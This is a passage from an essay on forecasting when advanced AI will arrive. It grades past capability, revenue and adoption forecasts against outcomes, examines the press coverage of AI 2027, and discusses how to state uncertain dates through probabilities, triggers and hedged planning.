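A cleaner test is to ask the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this, nine months apart, with 264 experts and superforecasters from its panel, using the ten-level scale for how much AI will matter by 2040. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. An expected level already averages over the possible levels, so it shouldn't drift predictably. But the rise was small, and all 264 people saw the same nine months of AI news, so their revisions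 are closer to one observation than to 264.

Many people moved their forecast dates in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi thinks much of this was people "fixing their failure to update previously". He points out that six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Opus 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If that estimate was credible, forecasters could have moved sooner. But a company's estimate of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside investigation that might have contradicted it, so some of the November movement was a reasonable response to news.

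### Capability forecasts that have come due

Short-range forecasts by the same kinds of people provide a more direct test. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and 38 of those questions can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the AI questions were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

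The same advances in language models produced all four results, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the misses. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the extrapolation either.

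An earlier Metaculus contest that paid for accuracy had a similar result. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Their average score was 0.70, on a scale where a positive score means a forecast was better than one that assumes no knowledge. The average for all of Metaculus's numerical questions was 2.17, so AI was unusually hard to forecast.

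People who follow AI closely did better over one year. At the turn of 2024 to 2025, 421 of them, mostly junior AI professionals who expected HLMI soon, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports the results:

| Measure | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
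| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance of happening.

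The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was further off. In late 2025, its median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

The size of that miss is uncertain because the problem set was small. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5, and that the four best earlier models had solved 3 between them. With 15 problems, chance alone gives a score of 33% a standard error of about 12 points. But the question counts the best score on any set, so lower scores on later, harder sets can't reduce the result.

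In spring 2026, the same panel expected the leading task horizon at 80% success to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

As soon as forecasts appear, a reader can also test whether they agree with each other. The panel's answers to two questions are hard to reconcile. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which means a doubling only every two and a half to three years. The panel may have expected a sharp slowdown, or the experts may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

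Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals and that he greatly underestimated progress in the other two. In August 2025 he thought AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

Todd gives two reasons. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated percentage points as equal steps, but benchmark scores at first follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

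The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If either proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

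Some capability forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. It also rates as "mostly false" Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. About six years after the 2016 survey, Asterisk reviewed its 32 milestones and judged the researchers "just right" overall. Forecasts have been too late mainly in the years since, when progress sped up.

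### Forecasts of use and effects

Deployment does not always lag behind expectations, since forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low. The 421 forecasters of 2025 expected it to reach $16 billion, about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many also expected revenue only to double or triple, when it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19 billion.

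Forecasters continued to underestimate AI's growth into 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may be too high.

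Predictions that AI would take over jobs or change society have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims and had settled five by September. Four were wrong: Hinton's about radiologists, one of Musk's, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky was right in his bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

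Five claims are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Todd is less critical of company leaders, and thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. But 18 months is still three times as long as they predicted.

An older forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 year-by-year story about AI, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows the same split between capability and effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate but lists some exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, while the rise in AI-written propaganda he predicted was small. The 421 forecasters likewise expected three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. Most forecasters expected no large effect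 on growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

The claim that AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast and deployment later is only partly true. Panels of forecasters underestimated both benchmark progress and how much customers would pay, while company leaders expected both capabilities and deployment too soon. The evidence that deployment comes late is mostly about replacing workers and changing society, which fits the short lag to first use and the longer lag to reorganised work described in the section on adoption.

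The conclusion that AI capabilities arrived early also depends on how well benchmarks reflect real work. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap, but according to Naam, no more than about tenfold. A forecaster who expected little from AI in 2026 could therefore have been roughly right about its performance in real work despite being wrong about every benchmark.

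### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains so many numerical predictions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, compared 15 of these with events and calculated a pace for each, where 100% means that reality was moving as fast as the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%.

The story's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored only 74.5%, achieving a fifth of the expected gain. Task horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, or 66% of the pace in a curve they had published by mistake.

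The pace of progress can be converted into a date. In the story, which begins in April 2025, AI fully automates coding 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

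The result depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. The median of the 15 separate predictions is 84%, which would date automated coding to about May 2027. The authors preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they are less uncertain about computing power than about what a given amount of it can do. Their reason is sensible, but the choice moves the date by seven months.

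A pace of 65% also doesn't show that the forecast failed because, as Todd notes, the story followed its authors' most likely date, and their medians were later. In the lognormal example, the mode is 3.7 years and the median is 10, so progress toward an event that happened exactly at the median would be at 37% of the pace implied by the mode.

By August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November they inferred from METR's report that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the story, although the speed-up from AI had been one of the lowest-scoring parts early in the year. One of the authors explained in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had helped at the start, and much less from slow growth since. Progress went from far behind the story to well ahead of it in nine months on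 two closely related, though not identical, measures, so how well the forecast can be tested depends on how good the measurements are.

### From a one-year miss to a ten-year date

If someone's forecasts for 2025 were too low, a single miss over one year gives them little reason to move their HLMI date earlier, because it is mostly noise. In the random-walk formula from the second section, with ten years of data, a misjudged growth rate causes 9% of the squared error at a lead time of one year, 23% at three years and half at ten. Several misses in the same direction are better evidence that the assumed rate was too low, and most of the panels' recent benchmark misses were in the same direction.

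Correcting a forecast for the observed pace of progress still leaves a wide range of dates. Grades of *AI 2027* put progress at 65% or 90% of the predicted pace. If those rates applied to a milestone that another forecast placed ten years away, it would take about 15 or 11 years to arrive. Checking one-year benchmark forecasts also doesn't test how capable a system must be to count as HLMI, or how long firms will take to reorganise.

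The forecasters with the best short-run scores don't agree about the long run either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost uncorrelated with views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Adopting the dates of the most accurate forecasters of 2025 would therefore be little better than adopting those of forecasters picked at random.

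Questions on which early and late forecasters disagree would help more. If one gives a result an 80% chance within a year and the other gives it 20%, either outcome favours one of them by 4 to 1. That is stronger evidence than five years of waiting gave for forecasters with medians of 3 and 15 years. Rare events give much less balanced evidence. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome would favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

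Success rates on real work inside AI companies are a promising indicator, because forecasters with late dates often doubt that benchmark gains carry over to real work. OpenAI has published these rates for a series of months, but Google has published them for only one period. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI would also help, since self-reports can mislead. In METR's first such trial, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about twice as fast at coding. The settings differed, which is a reason to repeat the same trial every year.

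The tournament's 2030 questions about aggregate effects include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Epoch AI suspects that the 2025 forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had little good data to extrapolate from. Measurements that start now should therefore improve later forecasts as well as test current ones.

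Another useful measurement would separate AI's contribution to AI research from the contribution of spending. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. The cause may hardly affect a forecast for the next two years, but it matters a great deal over ten or more, because spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely, while a speed-up that comes from AI itself could continue or grow.

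## How to state uncertainty about distant dates

Most people who hear a forecast remember one year from it, even if the forecaster published a whole distribution. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts makes it easy to see what they lose, because he published all of it. His most likely year, as the first section mentioned, is 2028, with a 27% chance by then, his median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. In the essay that Forethought published in March 2026, Toby Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential term:

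| Presidential term | Chance during the term | Chance by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean three to five. Based on the table and the median, only about a fifth to a quarter of Kokotajlo's probability falls between three and five years from March 2026. A government that planned only for the next president's term, the most likely of the four periods, would ignore 65% of the probability.

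Naming a single year also exposes the forecaster to complaints. According to Ord, academics may hope that people will understand the year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who names her median year will hear those complaints about half the time. If Kokotajlo had named only his most likely year, he would have expected a 73% chance of hearing them.

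Forecasting a single year can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. People who worry about AI often say it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. More cautious commentators say ten or twenty years is more likely than two or three. These claims are compatible, and Ord believes both.

### How the press read *AI 2027*

The best-known example of a distribution shrinking to one year is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the introduction, they called the story their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures", but also wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". When they began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. His median moved to 2028 two months before publication, but they kept 2027 in the story because changing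 it would have meant a lot of rewriting. In November 2025 they added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

By then the story had spread widely. Vice President JD Vance had read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). At the end of December the group released its new model, which gave later dates, and newspapers reported that the experts now expected the end of the world later. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

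AI Futures complained about the mistake mentioned in the first section, comparing an old most likely year with one run of the new model. It also wrote that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were once confident that a milestone would be reached in 2027. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post* had presented the new model's run as Kokotajlo's opinion, although the group's website used Eli Lifland's parameters by default. The *Washington Post* had also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians for two different milestones.

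These mistakes made the change look larger than it was. TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", a delay of around five years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. A technology site ran eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) on 7 January 2026, but by April Kokotajlo's dates were moving earlier again.

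The authors wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article, as one of the authors reported in the comments under the AI Futures post. The authors accept part of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new most likely year. The title was probably a bigger problem. A reader who sees "2027" on the cover and "predictive accuracy" in the introduction could reasonably think the authors expected these events in 2027.

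The same confusion could easily happen again. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. That year is a policy goal, but someone who sees only the two titles could conclude that the group has moved its forecast by 13 years.

### Words or numbers

Forecasters who want to avoid false precision often use words such as "likely" or "a real possibility", but readers can misunderstand them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, and wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

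The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by giving its words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) examined how members of the public in 24 countries understood this wording. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but the gap was smaller when the sentence also included the numerical range.

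Verbal terms would be too coarse for dates even if every reader knew their definitions. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance that AI matches top experts passes 33% some time in 2029 and reaches 66% around the end of 2033. For any year-end in between, the IPCC's term would be "about as likely as not", so a reader couldn't tell a 35% chance from a 63% chance.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy such wording loses. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The top 2% of each year's participants were called superforecasters. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. All the forecasts were percentages. The researchers sorted them into the categories that intelligence analysts use,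 replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

| Wording | Categories | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We judge" or "we believe" | 2 | 31% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 12% | 236% |
| Seven terms of equal width | 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| Official US terms since 2015 | 7, narrower at the ends | 0.7% | 6% |

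The superforecasters lost so much accuracy because many of their answers were close to 0% or 100% and correct. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding to three categories changes her answer to 16.7% and raises her score to 0.028, about 70 times as high. A few such questions pull the averages up, but the median rise in superforecasters' scores with two categories was still 142%.

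The test is limited evidence about AI dates, because people made these forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. Rounding also reduced accuracy on the questions with the longest time horizons in the tournament, but none of them was about events several years away.

The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Anyone forecasting for 2040 is unlikely to manage finer steps than the best forecasters did for next month, so rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% seems reasonable for a distant date. If a forecaster believes 37% and writes 40%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0009. Very small chances are an exception, because rounding 1% to 5% barely affects the score but could lead a government to spend five times as much on preparing.

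#### Precise probabilities and imprecise dates

A forecaster can give a precise probability for a milestone without being able to give a precise year. For dates, the common objection that numbers claim more knowledge than anyone has confuses these two kinds of precision. Suppose a forecaster knows that a milestone has exactly a 3% chance of happening in each year that it hasn't happened yet. Her probabilities couldn't be more precise, but her 80% interval runs from about 3 to 76 years. She can honestly write "3% a year", but if she writes "2049", her median date, most readers will think she knows something about the late 2040s that she doesn't.

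### Ranges, charts and fixed years

A range such as "2027 to after 2050" shows that the date is uncertain, but not which part of the range is more likely, and many readers will look at the middle. The middle of 2027 to 2050 is 2038 or 2039, more than eight years after Kokotajlo's median. Readers may also think the forecaster has ruled out dates outside the range, rather than given them a 20% chance.

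Fan charts, which central banks publish for inflation, surround the central forecast with bands that widen over time. They are designed to show values on a given date, so a reader who wants the date of a milestone has to draw a horizontal line at the milestone's level and see where the bands cross it. If part of the fan never reaches the line, the chart also shows a chance that the milestone won't happen in the period drawn. This method works for a quantity that only rises, but if the quantity can fall back, as unemployment can, the fan would miss cases where it crossed the line and returned.

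Uncertainty about dates is better stated as the probability that the event will happen by each of a few fixed years. "28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037" is short enough for a newspaper, shows that early dates are more likely than distant ones, and leaves 24% for later dates or never. This form also lets others score the forecast and check whether its revisions drift, as described in the section on testing forecasts.

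One known weakness of this format is that the dates depend on how the question is asked. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years implied much later dates than those who gave years for fixed probabilities. A forecaster can guard against this by answering both ways before publishing. This can reveal an inconsistency that readers given only one answer couldn't see, such as putting HLMI at 30% by 2045 but also naming 2045 as the 50% date.

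Forecasters may be able to state their uncertainty openly without losing much trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments used facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, where the range is usually narrow, so people may react differently to a range of several decades.

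### Does expert disagreement require a wide distribution?

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. By transformative AI he means systems that are capable of taking over the world and have doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress. He argues that nearly everyone should have a distribution about this wide.

Ord's first premise is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range of dates. Someone confident of 2029 has to believe that the people who say 2045 are very unlikely to be right. He doubts she can know this, because when two equally well-informed people disagree, each is right about half the time. Many of the experts also come from different fields, so no one person can judge all their evidence.

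When experts disagree about a date, a forecaster needs a wide distribution only if she can't tell who is right. Suppose three experts name 2029, 2036 and 2051, and each is sure to within a year or so. If she trusts them equally, her 80% interval has to run from about 2028 to 2052, even though each expert's own interval is narrow. But if she has good reason to put 92% of her trust in the first expert, her interval is hardly wider than that expert's.

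The AI Futures Project thinks that it sometimes can. It prefers its own forecast to expert surveys because most experts don't seem to have thought much about the question, and their answers change with the wording of the question, which supports this. But the evidence on this point favours Ord. Lack of thought is a reason to discount the average respondent, but not Ege Erdil, who helped build a model of his own and still has a much later median. Past accuracy doesn't show whose forecast to trust either, since people who did well on short-range AI questions held almost every view about the long range.

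Some of the disagreement, though, arises only because people are forecasting different events. A forecaster who averages their dates gets a wide distribution that doesn't describe any particular event. She should pick one event first, which may narrow her distribution.

Ord's second premise is that many of the experts have wide distributions themselves. When Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil forecast in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Epoch AI collected forecasts of transformative AI the same year, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. If the experts are this uncertain, someone who adopted her favourite expert's view would also have a wide distribution.

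This premise has weakened since March 2026. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder was only a little over three years wide. His colleagues' intervals were still far wider, and the automated coder is an easier milestone than AI that matches top experts at everything, but his example suggests that the right width depends on the milestone. A forecaster can reasonably give a narrow interval for something close, well defined and on a measured trend, and a very wide one for AI's effect on employment.

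### When width becomes an excuse

A wide distribution can be convenient for people who would rather do nothing. Ord expects that some government ministers, told that AI might arrive in 3 years or in 30, will pick whichever date suits them because the experts can't rule it out. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

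Others may want to wait until the forecasts become more certain. Ord thinks this is unlikely to happen until AI's effects have begun, when only crude responses will be left. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, but this isn't guaranteed.

Forecasters can also misuse wide ranges. A forecast of "some time in the next 3 to 100 years" is almost impossible to refute if it comes without probabilities. Ord's distribution is more informative to a minister because it gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years and about a 20% chance within five.

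A forecaster with a wide distribution should still react to news. Ord still gave 2038 as his median when the podcast host Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July 2026. Keeping the same median may have been right, since slower and faster possibilities can balance. But a forecaster whose probabilities all stay exactly the same after a year of unexpectedly fast progress should be able to explain why.

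### How much precision a decision needs

Many decisions depend on a single probability by a single date. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if AI matched top experts within three years. It is worth paying for if the chance of that is above 1/20, or 5%. Ord's 10% and Kokotajlo's 28% are both above 5%, so a planner can go ahead without working out which of them is right. (Ord's milestone is harder to reach than Kokotajlo's, so on the same milestone their numbers would be closer.)

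If the precaution would prevent a loss of only $5 million, the chance has to be above 20% to justify it. The planner should then go ahead if she believes Kokotajlo but not if she believes Ord, so it makes sense to spend time and money on a better forecast. Better forecasts are valuable only when the threshold lies between the probabilities she considers credible, because otherwise they wouldn't change her decision.

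Ord uses writing a book as an example of a longer project. He estimates that a book has its main influence about five years after the author starts planning it. On his numbers, there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the book pointless, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. On Kokotajlo's numbers, the chance of being too late is a little over half, so the expected value falls to a little under half. Suppose the author's next best project would take effect immediately and is worth half as much as a book that arrives in time. The book is then the better choice on Ord's numbers, while the two projects are about equally good on Kokotajlo's.

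In general, a project that produces results after T years keeps a share of its value equal to 1 minus the chance that AI arrives within T years. Calculating this share doesn't require knowing whether AI will arrive in 2034 or 2044. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI.

For other decisions, even knowing exactly when AI will gain a capability would help little. A student thinking of becoming a radiologist needs to know how many radiologists hospitals will want between roughly 2037 and 2070. As the section on adoption showed, that number depends at least as much on liability rules and the demand for scans as on when AI can read scans.

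#### Hedging between early and late dates

A single author has to choose one project, but a government or a foundation can divide its money. Suppose it can spend on work that helps only if AI arrives within five years and on work that helps only if AI arrives later, and that each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same benefit. If p is the chance of early arrival and a doubling of the early work does w times as much good as a doubling of the late work would, then the best share for early work is

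share = p × w / (p × w + 1 − p)

With p at 20% and w at 1, the share is also 20%. If early work does twice as much good because the world would be less prepared, w is 2 and the share rises to 33%. With w still at 2 and p at 50%, the share would be 67%. People who disagree sharply about dates would split the money differently, but none would spend it all on one side. If returns didn't diminish, the best plan would be to spend everything on whichever side has the higher product of probability and benefit.

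Ord thinks that governments, universities and charities spend too little on preparing for AI to arrive early. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk are betting on early dates instead of preparing for a range of dates. He grants that work on early dates has the advantages of being more concrete and having fewer people doing it, but some of the most useful projects grow for years. Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income to charity, had more than 10,000 members 17 years after he helped to found it in 2009.

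Plans for later dates also need to be different, because the world will have changed. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035 China may have a strong chip industry of its own, partly because American export controls gave it a reason to build one, and today's leading companies may have collapsed. A plan that depends on who is in charge now will therefore be less useful the later AI arrives. Ord advises people to specialise in different dates, so that their projects together cover the range.

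### Scenarios and triggers in place of a date

In RAND's review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of planning around a date. They compare this to how the United States prepares for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Planners would choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that governments are not adequately prepared for, including some in which AGI arrives very soon.

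Human researchers directed, checked and revised the RAND text, but large language models wrote most of it, so its figures need verifying. Its dates for HLMI and full automation of labor match those in the AI Impacts survey. But it describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, when the survey told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible. It also puts the effect of question wording at 10 to 15 years, while the survey's dates for HLMI differed by 17 years between the two forms of the question. Neither mistake affects the advice about planning.

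However, scenarios without probabilities can help an official see what might go wrong, but not decide how much to spend on preventing it. In the earlier example, a 10% chance justified a precaution worth $20 million but not one worth $5 million. Choosing which scenarios are plausible enough to include also requires a rough judgment of probability. The history of *AI 2027* also suggests leaving the year out of a scenario's title.

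Triggers, the more useful half of the proposal, are observable events that officials agree in advance to treat as reasons to revise their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples, either of which would mean that plans based on late dates need revision: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also suggest that security measures should follow what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for signs in the labour market.

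The first example must specify a success rate to be usable. Two working weeks are 80 hours. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the leading system will reach 80 hours around March 2027 at 50% success and around the start of 2028 at 80%. Officials who hadn't agreed on a rate could therefore disagree for most of a year about whether the trigger had been met. The second example is even harder to apply, because outsiders can't observe how much research AI does inside a company.

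A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a new law takes 18 months to pass and must be in force before AI can do tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 working hours. If the task horizon doubles every 131 days, it doubles 4.2 times in 18 months, so the trigger should be set at about 110 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, it doubles 6.2 times, and the trigger should be set at about 28 hours. Triggers therefore still require a forecast, but only a year or two ahead instead of decades, and forecasts are much more accurate over that shorter period.

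A cautious planner would choose 28 hours and accept some false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the first response is small, such as drafting the law, but it could do a lot if the trigger sets off something hard to reverse. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, much of this preparation would have to happen very quickly or come too late.

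### A model statement

A forecast for ten or more years ahead can fit everything a planner needs on half a page. The numbers, forecasters and testing institute in the example below are invented. The example gives no single year, but a reader can work out that the median falls in the mid-2040s.

The group's forecasts have to be consistent with each other. It puts the chance by 2040 at 45%. It gets the same figure by averaging its forecasts with and without a limit on computing power, weighted by how likely each case is (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 50%). Averaging the forecasts of its two equally large camps (20% and 70%) also gives 45%, as does averaging the forecasts it would make after each possible result of a future test, weighted by the chance of each result (0.2 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.5 × 45%). If this last average were 55%, the group would be expecting to raise its forecast and should raise it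 now.

A newspaper will shorten any such statement, so the forecasters should write the short version themselves. Ord's summary of his own view in the interview with Wiblin is a good pattern: transformative AI could well come before the current presidency ends, but it probably won't. For the example, the short version could be "This could happen by 2030 but probably won't, and there is a fair-sized chance, 30%, that it won't have happened by 2060." The full version is:

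> We issued this forecast on 10 December 2026 and will revise it every December. We are forecasting when AI systems on general sale will be able to do 90% of the occupations that people can do entirely from home. An AI system can do an occupation if it completes at least 80% of a sample of real assignments, some of them a month long, without help and for no more than a person would cost. The testing institute will publish the results each year. We give this a 15% chance of happening by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2040 and 70% by the end of 2060, and a 10% chance of never happening. These figures allow for wars, recessions and new laws. We think there is a 20% chance that governments will agree on a strict and lasting limit on computing power in the next few years. The chance by 2040 would be 25% with such a limit and 50% without one. We disagree mainly about whether AI that does well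 at tasks a computer can check will soon do as well at work that needs judgment. The half of us who think it will would put the chance by 2040 at 70%, and the other half would put it at 20%. If the institute's results for 2028 show that AI completed more than half of the month-long assignments, which we think has a 20% chance, we will raise our forecast to 30% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If AI completed fewer than a tenth, which we think has a 30% chance, we will lower it to 5% by 2030 and 35% by 2040. Any result in between would leave our forecast about the same.
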